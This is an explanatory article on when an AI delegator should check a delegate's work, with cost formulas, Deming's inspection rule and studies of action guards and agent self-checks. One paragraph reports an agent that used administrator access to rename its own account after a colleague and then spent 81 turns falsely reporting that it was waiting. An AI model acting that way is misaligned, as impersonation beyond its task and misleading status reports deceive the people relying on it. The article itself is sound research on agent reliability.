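Putting the steps most likely to fail first seems sensible, because less work is wasted. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the mathematics of finding out whether a system works by testing its parts one at a time, at the lowest cost. If every part has to work and the tests are independent, the best order is to test parts in increasing order of cost divided by probability of failure. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969 each found this rule independently.

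For two steps, the rule follows from comparing the two orders. Let step A cost a and fail with probability x, and let step B cost b and fail with probability y. Doing A first costs a + (1 − x)b on average, and doing B first costs b + (1 − y)a. Doing A first therefore costs less on average when ay < bx, or equivalently a/x < b/y.

If steps A and B each cost 10, and A fails one time in ten while B fails four times in ten, their ratios of cost to probability of failure are 100 and 25. Doing B first costs 16 on average, and doing A first costs 19. If B costs 50 instead, its ratio rises to 125, and doing A first costs slightly less, even though B is still more likely to fail.

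All of this assumes the agent stops when a step fails. If both steps fail silently, the agent pays for both in either order. When a step fails sometimes loudly and sometimes silently, only the loud failures save money, so the delegator should divide the step's cost by its probability of failing loudly. Suppose again that both steps cost 10, but only a tenth of B's failures are loud. B then fails loudly with probability 0.04, so its ratio is 250 and A should go first, even though B is four times as likely to fail.

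The rule is useful only where the agent can choose the order. The payment, for example, has to follow the update, however risky either step is. The rule also relies on the results being independent. Ünlüyurt reports that the problem is NP-complete when the results can depend on one another, so no known efficient method always finds the optimal order.

### Failures that surface later

Many failures are neither seen immediately nor hidden for the whole plan. Suppose that in the five-step example, each failure comes to light after the agent has run a certain number of further steps, and the agent then stops. Leaving damage aside, the plan has these values:

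| Further steps before the failure surfaces | Expected cost | Plan value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.95 | 18.1 |
| 1 | 44.39 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 47.10 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 49.00 | 10.0 |
| 4 or more | 50.00 | 9.0 |

The first step of delay does the most harm because it wastes one more step after almost any failure, whereas a longer delay often runs past the end of the plan, when no steps are left to waste. Damage depends on where the harmful step comes in the plan. In the supplier example, the complaint about the unpaid invoice arrives after the payment, so the plan is worth 37, the same as if the complaint had never come.

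*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The unnoticed failure wasted those turns and also caused damage, because the agent never restored the account's original name.

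The same researchers examined 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs whose steps they could compare, the error occurred a median of 18 percent of the way through. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67 percent of the run. Because they counted the symptom as the step that gave the failing final output, or the end of the run, these figures measure how much work followed an error, not how soon an attentive agent could have found it.

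In 68 of the 95 runs, an agent could have found the error sooner because something in the record contradicted it before the failure, but in 60 of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. Agents responded to some problem in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. The formula for a seen failure therefore applies only if an agent acts on the evidence. If the agent reads the evidence and carries on, the consequences are the same as if the failure had been silent.

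Wang and colleagues used a language model for the annotation in this study and had no measure of human agreement. Almost none of the runs interacted with a shared or outside system, so they provide little evidence about damage.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, measured spending after a sign of trouble. Their three-agent system attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching and the use of tools. It produced no usable answer in 67 runs. In 56 of these, a monitor had given at least one warning, for example that the system was repeating an action, and on average 58.1 percent of the tokens came after the first warning. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work.)

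This measure leaves out silent failures. A run counted as usable if the agent in charge marked its answer usable, but a language model compared 30 of those answers with the reference answers and judged only 12 correct. By Poole's definition, the money spent on the other 18 also bought nothing.

A failed run can also cost more than a successful one. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compared seven harnesses on one software task, found that the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, against 81,510 for the median completed run. The five-step example assumes that every step costs 10, which may be too low for an agent struggling with the results of an earlier failure. The paper calculates its ordinary cost figures only from completed runs and reports the cost of failure separately. A delegator choosing a plan has to include both, because it doesn't know in advance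 whether the run will fail.

An unnoticed failure can use few tokens and still take up a lot of time. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a test in which the model rejected one of its settings and the harness suppressed the error. Every task ended after a single call to the model, so the run used few tokens, but it produced a plausible log. This and two other operational failures took up more calendar time than any of the research questions. A person may also have to find the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system, concludes that the best detector of silent failures was a human reading the output.

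### Whether the later costs are sunk

An obvious objection to including downstream costs is that they are sunk. Once the delegator has made the payment, the 30 is gone whatever it does next, and a rational agent ignores sunk costs.

That is right for decisions made after the payment, but when the delegator chooses its plan, it has spent nothing and can still avoid the 30 by choosing another plan. After the second agent reports "done", the delegator has spent the 5 but not the 30. Going ahead is then worth 42 and abstaining is worth 0, or 37 and −5 if the delegator counts the 5. The difference is 42 either way, so the sunk 5 cannot affect the choice.

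An agent that evaluates a plan only after costs are sunk can end up finishing plans it should never have started. In the five-step example with silent failures, suppose the damage is 25 and arises only from the final step. At the start, the plan is worth −1.2. Before the fifth step, the agent has spent 40 and still doesn't know whether the earlier steps succeeded. Ignoring the 40 already spent, it finds that finishing is worth 59.0 − 10 − 10.2 = 38.8, so it should finish. Both calculations are correct. The agent's only mistake was to begin, which it could have avoided only by counting the later costs at the start.

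The objection is sound for costs that the delegator will pay whichever plan it chooses. If the 30 were a share of a fixed monthly fee for the payment system, the delegator would owe it even after abstaining, so the 30 should not count against the payment.

Agents can avoid some downstream costs by stopping runs that are likely to fail. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a way to predict failure during the first few rounds of a task from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. It reports that aborting the runs most likely to fail saved up to 60.2 percent of computing cost when the target was to keep 90 percent of the runs that would have succeeded.

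### Losses counted twice and successes left out

Damage covers only losses beyond the downstream cost, so a delegator should not count the wasted payment as damage. If it raised the damage from 40 to 70 because the failed payment also wasted 30, it would value silent delegation at 31 instead of 37. It also should not subtract the lost benefit, because the formula already counts the 100 only in the 80 percent of cases where the payment is correct. Subtracting 0.2 × 100 for the missed goal would reduce the value from 37 to 17.

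Such mistakes can make an agent reject a good plan. In the five-step example with damage of 20, the plan is worth 0.9. About 9.0 of its costs come from steps that follow a failure, and counting them again as part of the damage would lower the plan's value to −8.2. Poole's definition helps prevent this because it scores each world once, by its final state, so any costs along the way have to be part of that state.

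The opposite mistake is to assume that nothing of value can follow a failure. Suppose a quarter of the payments sent to the supplier's old account still arrive and do no damage. The chance of a correct payment then rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the chance of damage falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and silent delegation is worth −35 + 85 − 6 = 44.

Part of a plan may also have value by itself. Kamar and colleagues point out that if Alice fails to make the main course, Bob's appetizer is still worth something, although chopped onions are worth nothing if the dish they were for fails. Amir, Grosz and Stern (2014), in *To Share or Not to Share?*, build on this method and credit the value of each part when an agent completes it. A delegator that counts only the final goal will undervalue such plans and may stop after a failure when the remaining steps are still worth doing.

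Agents sometimes recover from failures. In one of the GAIA runs, the agent that executed programs failed three times in a row, yet the system reached a usable answer that the evidence supported fairly well. Li, Yan and colleagues therefore advise against stopping automatically at every warning. But an agent can recover from one problem and still fail the task. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, loops wasted 66 percent of the steps in failed tasks of more than 50 steps. The agents got out of the loops 54 percent of the time, but the tasks still failed.

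*BAGEN* (2026) measured what an agent loses by giving up too readily. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. If reaching the goal is worth 100, a 4.2-point fall means an average loss of 4.2 across all runs, so stopping early is worthwhile only if the average saving is larger.

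## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

Delegating the update of the supplier's bank details is worth 51 if the delegator can see a failure and stop, and 37 if it can't. The delegator could check for a failure by opening the supplier's record before paying, but checking has a cost, so the delegator needs to know the highest cost at which it is still worthwhile.

A check is worth its *value of information*, which is how much better the agent can expect to do because the check may change its next action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the underlying principle from Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. A check that cannot change what the agent does is worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removes. If the delegator will pay the supplier whatever the record shows, it should not spend anything on opening the record.

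### Why a check cannot make a fixed action safer

It is tempting to score a check by how much it reduces the risk of the planned action. Wang and colleagues give a short proof that this reduction is always zero on average. Suppose the agent will take action *a* whatever the check shows. Its belief gives each state *s* a probability b(s), and L(a, s) is the loss from taking the action in that state. In state *s*, the check produces observation *o* with probability Pr(o | s), and the agent then updates its belief to b(s | o). Averaged over everything the check might show, the expected loss is

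Σₒ Pr(o) Σₛ b(s | o) L(a, s) = Σₛ b(s) L(a, s) Σₒ Pr(o | s) = Σₛ b(s) L(a, s)

The first step works because Pr(o) b(s | o) and b(s) Pr(o | s) both equal the probability that *s* and *o* occur together. The second works because the probabilities of all possible observations in a given state add up to 1. The result equals the expected loss before the check, so the agent has spent resources on the check without reducing its expected loss.

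For example, suppose a check on the bank details gives a false pass for 30 percent of failed updates and a false alarm for 10 percent of good ones. A payment to the old account loses the 30 paid and causes 40 in damage, for a total loss of 70. The update has a 0.2 probability of having failed, so the expected loss before the check is 0.2 × 70 = 14. The check passes the update with probability 0.78, which lowers the expected loss to 5.4, and raises an alarm with probability 0.22, which increases it to 44.5. The average is still 14, so the delegator benefits from the check only if it holds back the payment after an alarm.

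The proof assumes that the check does not change the world. But asking the second agent to confirm the update may prompt it to correct the record. Asking can then be worthwhile even if the delegator ignores the answer, because it serves as a second attempt at the update rather than as a check.

Language models often buy checks that cannot help them. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 simulated collaborations with stated probabilities and costs, so the best decision could be calculated exactly. In 74 of them, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, and in 32 of those 74 the best choice was not to test. Together, the seven models still bought 108 tests in those 32 scenarios. Of these tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

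The other 47 tests had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the later expected loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so at least one current model can make these decisions well when it has the probabilities and costs.

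### What a perfect check is worth

Suppose that opening the record always shows which account it holds, and let *k* now be the price of the check. After the second agent reports "done", paying without a check has an expected value of 42, as calculated earlier. If the delegator checks first and pays only when the record is right, it gains 100 − 30 = 70 with probability 0.8, so its expected gain is 56 − *k*. The check is therefore worth buying if *k* is below 14. Subtracting the 5 for the update changes the two values to 51 − *k* and 37 but leaves this threshold the same.

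The delegator can get more out of the check if it can do something better than stop. Suppose it can ask for the update once more, with the same chance of success, and check that attempt too. The plan is then worth

51 − k + 0.2 × (51 − k) = 61.2 − 1.2k

The factor is 1.2 because the delegator pays for a second check one time in five. This plan is better than paying without checking as long as 1.2k is less than 61.2 − 37 = 24.2, so the delegator can pay up to about 20 per check.

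If a check costs 20, though, the second one is not worth making. If it finds a failure, the delegator can only stop, so the check is worth 14. When *k* is between 14 and 21.4, the delegator does best to check the first update, ask again if it failed, and then pay without checking the second attempt. That plan is worth 51 − k + 0.2 × 37 = 58.4 − k.

These limits also depend on what else the delegator could do without a check. Entering the same bank details twice does no harm, so the delegator could ask for the update twice without checking, then pay. If the two attempts fail independently, the record is right with probability 0.96, and the plan is worth −10 + 0.96 × 70 − 0.04 × 70 = 54.4. The plan with a checked retry is better than this only while *k* is below about 5.7. But if the first attempt failed because the second agent misunderstood the request, a repeat will probably fail the same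 way. If a repeat is certain to fail, the delegator can only stop, and a check is again worth at most 14.

### What an imperfect check is worth

Now take the check with 30 percent false passes and 10 percent false alarms, and suppose that the delegator stops after an alarm. The check catches a failure with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and saves 70 each time. It rejects a good update with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and each time the delegator misses a gain of 70. The check is therefore worth

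0.14 × 70 − 0.08 × 70 = 9.8 − 5.6 = 4.2

This is less than a third of the value of a perfect check, although the imperfect one catches seven failures in ten. False alarms cause much of the loss in value because four in five updates are good, so the check has many more chances to reject good work than to catch bad work. If the false-alarm rate rose above 17.5 percent, an update that triggered an alarm would still be more likely to be good than bad. The delegator should then pay regardless of the result, so the check would be worth nothing.

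*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for false citations, reaches a similar conclusion about checks by language models. These checks cost about a hundred times as much per citation as rule-based tools, and they are worth the expense only when errors are common or when a person reviews the alarms and filters out the false ones.

A second check helps because a false alarm no longer means losing a good payment. Suppose the delegator uses the imperfect check on every update and follows each alarm with a perfect check costing 10. It keeps the full 9.8 from the failures it catches and needs the perfect check in only 22 percent of cases, at an average cost of 2.2 per update, so the first check is worth 9.8 − 2.2 = 7.6 before its own cost. Using the perfect check on every update would leave a net gain of only 4, so using both checks is better if the first costs less than 3.6.

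### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers face the same problem when parts arrive from a supplier. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for it in his book *Out of the Crisis*. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the rule assumes that there is one type of part, that the manufacturer tests every finished product, that the product fails if the part is defective and passes otherwise, and that replacement parts are available.

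Let *p* be the share of defective parts. Inspecting every part costs the price of one inspection per part, plus *p* times the price of a replacement. Inspecting none costs *p* times the price of a replacement and of repairing the finished product. The replacement appears on both sides and cancels out. The manufacturer should therefore inspect every part if

p > cost of inspecting one part / cost of repairing one finished product

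and otherwise inspect none. Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than the better of these two policies, because the comparison comes out the same way for every part. Baudin (2017) calls the ratio a tipping point and notes that Deming denounced acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a sample from each shipment, as a waste of money.

One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit for $0.30. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would save money only if more than 1 percent of circuits were defective. Only 0.015 percent were, so the company was wasting almost the whole $0.30 on each circuit, or about $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would save money if more than 0.05 percent of transactions contained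 a mistake. Since 0.1 percent did, the store should have checked them all.

For the supplier payment, accepting a defective update costs 70. The delegator should check when 0.2 is greater than *k*/70, which again means *k* is below 14.

The rule works only if the failure rate is stable. SPC for Excel stresses that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's process is under control. Likewise, a delegator that has stopped routine checks on a reliable delegate still needs to check occasionally, at random, to find out whether the delegate has become less reliable.

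The rule also changes if the delegator can tell risky jobs from safe ones. Suppose half of the updates fail 5 percent of the time and the other half 35 percent, so the average is still 20 percent. If a perfect check costs 10 and catching a failure saves 70, a check is worth running when the chance of failure is above 10/70, or about 14 percent. Checking every update gains an average of 4 per update, but checking only the risky half gains 0.5 × (0.35 × 70 − 10) = 7.25.

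Deming's final test exposes every defect before the product leaves the factory. If a delegator has no such test, its estimate of the loss from accepting a failure has to include all the later steps and any damage.

### Proceed, check or abstain

So far, the payment has been worth making whether or not the agent checked first. When more is at stake, the agent may do better to decline the action, with or without a check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. It can reasonably send printed documents there without checking. Before sending a valuable item, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should not send the item. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't make the right choice in both from a score based on the memory alone. Likewise, it can't decide whether to act on a report of "done" from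 the report's reliability alone.

They prove that, as the possible loss from acting grows, the best decision can move from proceeding to checking and then to abstaining without a check. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a premise of the action is false. Checking carries a loss of 1 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether the premise is true or false. Abstaining carries a loss of 10. Acting carries no loss if the premise is true and a loss of L if it is false.

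Proceeding without a check has an expected cost of 0.2L. If the agent checks and obeys the result, there are two ways to incur a further cost:

- The check wrongly confirms a false premise, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the agent loses L.
- The check rejects the premise, rightly or wrongly, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the agent abstains at a cost of 10.

The expected cost of checking is therefore 1 + 2.6 + 0.02L = 3.6 + 0.02L. This is less than 0.2L when L is above 20, and less than the cost of abstaining, 10, when L is below 320.

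| Possible loss L | Proceed | Check, then decide | Abstain | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Proceed |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 10 | Proceed or check |
| 50 | 10 | 4.6 | 10 | Check |
| 100 | 20 | 5.6 | 10 | Check |
| 320 | 64 | 10 | 10 | Check or abstain |
| 500 | 100 | 11 | 10 | Abstain |

At a loss of 10, the agent would proceed even after a bad result, so the check only adds 1 to the expected loss. At a loss of 500, it would abstain even after a good result. A confirmed premise is still false with probability 0.02/0.74, or 2.7 percent, which makes the expected loss from proceeding 13.5, more than the loss from abstaining. A weak check is therefore useless when the stakes are high enough, because the risk that remains after a good result is still too high to proceed.

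How far the checking range extends depends heavily on how reliable the check is:

| Reliability of the check | Losses at which checking is best |
|---|---|
| 55% | None |
| 60% | 45 to 57.5 |
| 70% | 34 to 87 |
| 90% | 20 to 320 |
| 99% | 15.5 to 3,470 |
| 100% | Above 15, with no upper limit |

Even a perfect check is not always worth running. At high stakes its value is at most 0.8 × 10 = 8, because it saves the agent from abstaining only in the 80 percent of cases where the premise is true.

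The supplier payment shows the same pattern with the imperfect check. If the damage were below 10, the delegator should pay even after an alarm, so the check would be worthless. The check is worth 4.2 when the damage is 40, and its value peaks at 33.6 when the damage is 250, where paying unchecked is worth the same as abstaining. Above 810, a pass no longer justifies the payment, so the check is worthless again.

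### Tests of AMV-Guard

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that examines an agent's proposed action before the action reaches the tools. It deals only with actions that change something, and works as follows:

1. A language model and a set of rules based on the tools' descriptions list the premises that must be true for the action to be safe.
2. A statistical model estimates the probability that each remembered claim is wrong, from its age, its source, any conflicting claims and other features.
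3. For each check it can afford, the program calculates how much the result would improve the choice between proceeding and abstaining, and subtracts the price.
4. It runs the check with the highest positive value, updates the probabilities and calculates again. If no single check has positive value, it looks for a check that would be useful together with a second one.
5. When no check is worth buying, it proceeds if the remaining risk is acceptable and otherwise abstains. If a check has shown that a premise is almost certainly false, it sends the action back to the agent, which can propose another.

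The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents do things like send messages and change phone settings. The agent stored some facts, the researchers secretly changed the environment in most cases, and the agent then proposed an action from memory. A second test applied only the core of the method to AppWorld. Both tests also included a static version of the method that had the same information but could not choose new checks based on earlier results.

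| Test and policy | Harmful actions executed (share of all proposals) | Safe actions executed (share of safe proposals) | Coverage | Tasks completed | Checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, no checks | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 68.2% | 0 |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 100% | 62.7% | 74.6% | 1.98 |
| ToolSandbox, static version | 0% | 100% | 38.8% | 72.3% | 1.84 |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0% | 100% | 44.2% | 73.9% | 1.22 |
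| AppWorld, no checks | 18.9% | 100% | 100% | 35.5% | 0 |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 54.7% | 37.4% | 11.0% | 5.60 |
| AppWorld, static version | 8.4% | 72.6% | 59.5% | 30.5% | 2.66 |
| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 70.5% | 57.4% | 28.0% | 2.09 |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the policy allowed at least one action, including any the agent proposed after replanning. A policy that refuses every action causes no harm and needs no checks, so the other figures mean little without coverage.

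On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9 percent less than the static version's, and neither version let a harmful action through. AMV-Guard's coverage was only 44.2 percent, mainly because two-thirds of the proposed actions were harmful. It allowed every safe action. With two other language models, its checks cost 42.3 and 58.9 percent less than the static version's. With one of these models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, coverage was also 5.7 points lower and task completion 4.6 points lower than with the static version.

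The policy that checked everything spent more than AMV-Guard on ToolSandbox and still let through many harmful actions. After running its checks, it did not compare the remaining risk with the downside of abstaining.

The AppWorld results are less favourable. AMV-Guard's checks cost 21.3 percent less than the static version's, but it blocked almost three in ten safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks. With only 100 tasks, the difference in completion could easily be due to chance.

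The agent completed the most AppWorld tasks when it didn't check at all. AMV-Guard reduced task completion by 7.5 points, but it also reduced the share of runs with any harmful action by 9.5 points, from 19.5 to 10.0 percent, so whether it is an improvement depends on how bad the harm is. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) handles a similar trade-off by assigning one value to a verified success and another to the loss from a false pass, subtracting the extra running cost, and solving for the loss at which a verifier breaks even. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, AMV-Guard breaks even if a harmful action is about 0.8 times as bad as a completed task is good.

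### How deeply to check

A delegator can often choose how thoroughly to check a subtask. It might look at one field of the record, read the whole record, or call the bank. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice for a human worker who can hand a task to an AI system, but the equations apply equally to an AI delegator. The worker decides whether to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. If they find an error, they redo the task themselves.

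If *x* is the amount spent on checking, the net benefit of checking is

(1 − p) × ((b + ℓ)q − r) × φ(x) − x

The delegate succeeds with probability *p*. Success brings a benefit *b*, and failure brings a loss *ℓ*. Redoing the task costs *r* and succeeds with probability *q*. The share of the delegate's errors that the worker finds is φ(x), which starts at zero and rises more and more slowly because the worker finds the easiest errors first. The model has no false alarms.

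The delegator in the supplier example stops after finding a failure, so the middle bracket is 70 and the benefit is 14φ(x) − x. Suppose φ(x) = x / (x + 3.5), which has the same form as one of the functions Huang and colleagues use.

| Spent on checking | Share of failures found | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 7 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 10.5 | 75% | 0 |
| 14 | 80% | −2.8 |

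The delegator does best to spend 3.5 on checking and miss half of the failures. A deeper check would find more, but finding each further failure would cost more than it saves.

The best depth of checking also depends on whose losses the agent counts. Huang and colleagues show that a worker who cares less about success than the institution does can rationally check less than the institution wants. If the delegator in the example counted only a quarter of the 70, it would do best not to check at all. An AI agent with a strict spending limit and no penalty for a misdirected payment has much the same incentive.

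In the model, the worker's best choice is always one of three: do the work itself, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. The worker can switch abruptly between them, so a small improvement in its ability to find errors can lead it to delegate work it used to do itself. If its checks are still too weak by the institution's standards, the improvement leaves the institution worse off.

To show how data could supply the numbers, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7 percent of cases alone, the AI in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI's help in 39.5 percent. Working with the AI took the clinician about a third less time than working alone. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician spent most of the time with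 the AI on checking and found only 9.3 percent of its errors, so working alone would have been better. However, the success rates differ by only one to three cases, and the exercise assumes that the model is correct.

### Where the calculation is fragile

The value of a check depends on the probability of failure, which the agent may badly misjudge. If the delegator in the supplier example believes that "done" is true 95 percent of the time, it will value a perfect check at 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 and refuse to pay 5 for it. If the true figure is 80 percent, the check is worth 0.20 × 70 = 14, and skipping it loses an average of 9 per job. When failures are silent, the delegator may never find out, because it skipped the checks that would have revealed its mistake.

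Wang and colleagues measured the effect of poor probabilities by giving AMV-Guard the raw confidence scores attached to its premises. The program then ran no checks, and harmful actions went ahead in 65.8 percent of cases. With probabilities fitted to only a tenth of the training data, that figure fell to 3.4 percent, but the program blocked 14 percent of the safe actions. With all the data, it let no harmful actions through and blocked no safe ones.

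A model can still make the wrong decision when it has the correct probabilities. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability of each state their partners could be in. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones.

The size of the losses matters as much as the probabilities. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the loss while keeping the actions and evidence the same. AMV-Guard checked in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of the medium-loss cases and 62.8 percent of the high-loss cases. It executed harmful actions in 64.2 percent of the medium-loss cases and in none of the high-loss cases. If someone has to set the losses by hand and sets them too low, the program will skip checks it should have run.

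An agent also cannot judge the value of checking a premise it never thought of. Suppose the delegator confirms the supplier's account number but doesn't consider that the second agent may have entered the account under the wrong subsidiary. The delegator will treat the confirmed number as proof that the payment is safe. When AMV-Guard was tested on new types of tools and requests, it identified 92 to 96 percent of the critical premises, and harmful actions went ahead in 8 to 15 percent of cases.

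Some checks are useful only together. Suppose a payment needs both an account number and a bank code, and each is independently wrong with probability 0.2. A correct payment gains 70 and a wrong one loses 350, so without a check the delegator should abstain. If it confirms only one of them, the expected value of paying is 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 350 = −14, so it should still abstain, and either check alone is worth nothing. If it confirms both, it can pay safely. If each check costs *k* and the delegator runs the second only after the first has passed, the expected value of the pair is 0.64 × 70 − 1.8*k*, which is positive when *k* is just under 25 or less.

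An agent that considers one check at a time will never start on a pair of checks that are useful only together, so AMV-Guard looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. In development tests on ToolSandbox, this raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17 to 100 percent, with no harmful actions in either case. The average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213. AMV-Guard can still miss a group of three or more checks that are useful only together.

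Judging each job separately can also undervalue what the agent learns about a delegate it will use again. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent planned routes with two advisers over three rounds. In the first round, reserving both advisers' routes had a lower expected cost (1.837) than relying on one adviser (1.860), but the agent would learn only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which allowed better choices and reduced the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

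Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option that was cheaper in the short term in 14 of 15 such scenarios. Seven of these scenarios had a matching version in which the agent could buy the information as an explicit audit, and the model did so every time.

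## Choosing a check and knowing how far to trust it

A check's rates of false passes and false alarms, which the calculations so far took as given, depend largely on where the check gets its evidence. If the second agent misunderstood the request and updated the wrong supplier's record, it will probably open the same wrong record when the delegator asks it to confirm the update. A check is independent of the delegate to the extent that whatever causes an error in the work does not also cause an error in the check.

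These are the main kinds of check, from the least independent to the most:

| Kind of check | Example from the supplier payment | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate's assurance | The delegator asks the second agent if it is sure | Any failure the agent has not noticed or will not admit |
| The delegate's self-check | The second agent opens the record and compares it with the request | The agent opens the same wrong record |
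| A second model reading the report | Another model looks for problems in the second agent's report | A false report that is consistent with itself |
| A test on the output | A program tests the check digits of the account number | The agent entered another supplier's number, which is also valid |
| An invariant | The number of records holding the old account must fall by one | The agent changed another subsidiary that used the same account |
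| Reading the changed state | The delegator opens the supplier's record itself | The payment system still uses a stored copy of the old record |

The order is only a rough guide. A delegate that checks its own program with a compiler may have better evidence than a delegator that opens a record but has misunderstood which supplier to pay. Asking the delegate for an assurance adds almost nothing to its original report unless the question makes it look again, which turns the assurance into a self-check.

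### How reliable self-checks are

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a command line. In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It wrote a full proof and ran the compiler, which rejected one step. The agent corrected that step, recompiled the proof and finished with a correct solution. Although the agent chose the check, the compiler tested the proof independently of the reasoning that had produced the mistake.

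Ten models each attempted the 89 tasks of the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark three times. Three other language models annotated each run. They looked for the agent's first complete candidate, meaning the earliest solution it could have submitted, and classified what the agent's first round of checks on it showed. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and applied the benchmark's official test, so they could compare the result of the agent's own checks with whether the candidate was actually correct.

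| Measure | Definition | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Checks attempted | Share of runs with a complete candidate in which the agent then sought outside evidence about it | 99.53% |
| Initial accuracy | Share of first candidates that were correct | 31.93% |
| Errors detected | Share of incorrect candidates for which the check showed an error | 61.43% |
| Reliability of an error signal | Share of candidates with an error signal that were incorrect | 92.65% |
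| Good work passed | Share of correct candidates for which the check showed no error | 90.25% |
| Reliability of a pass | Share of candidates with no error signal that were correct | 51.52% |
| Errors repaired | Share of detected errors after which the final solution was correct | 49.36% |

The 51.52 percent is the probability that a first candidate was correct, given that it passed the agent's own check. Before the check, that probability was about 32 percent, so a pass was real but weak evidence of correctness. The figure is different from the share of checks that gave the right result and from the share of tasks the agents completed, which was 57.34 percent.

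A pass was weak evidence partly because the checks missed nearly four in ten errors, and partly because two-thirds of the candidates were wrong to begin with. If a delegate checked its work equally well but succeeded four times in five, like the second agent in the supplier example, about 90 percent of its passes would be right. But only about 61 percent of its error signals would be right, down from 93 percent, because it would have more good work to reject by mistake.

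The same effect complicates comparisons between models. The small model Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75 percent of its own errors, while GPT-5.5 detected only 49.60 percent of its own. But a pass from GPT-5.5 was right 64.21 percent of the time, compared with 29.75 percent for the smaller model, because GPT-5.5's first candidates were correct four times as often. A delegator should therefore ask for a check's false-pass and false-alarm rates, which here average about 39 and 10 percent, and combine them with its own estimate of how often the work fails.

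The annotators counted even narrow checks, so an agent could record a pass just by confirming that a file existed. They also counted an error as detected if the output plainly showed it, even if the agent didn't notice at first. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on 20 runs, the three annotator models matched human-corrected labels 77 to 87 percent of the time.

When a delegate says it found and fixed a problem, the work needs another check, because agents in this study failed to repair about half of the errors they detected.

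### Checks that bring in new evidence

A second model can read the delegate's report without sharing the delegate's history, but the report may contain no sign of an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested this with a catalog of 400 records. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions, using a service that returned only a count. In the faulty runs, the service's response looked normal but the count was usually wrong, for example because the service had ignored one of the conditions.

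Without any protection, seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0 percent of the faulty runs. That rate fell only to 71.7 percent when another model judged the results and advised the agent, and to 70.8 percent when the judge could block results. The judge could not detect the error because the number was plausible and nothing available to the judge showed that it answered a different question.

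Checks on an output work better when they also cover the work behind it. In an example from *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to measure the area of small vehicles in an aerial image. A tool marked pixels as vehicles and calculated their area as 506.626 square metres. It ran without error, and its result passed a set of fixed checks. A verifier then compared the marked pixels with the original image and found that they covered a swimming pool. After the agent refined the marking, the area was 34.170 square metres, within the accepted range.

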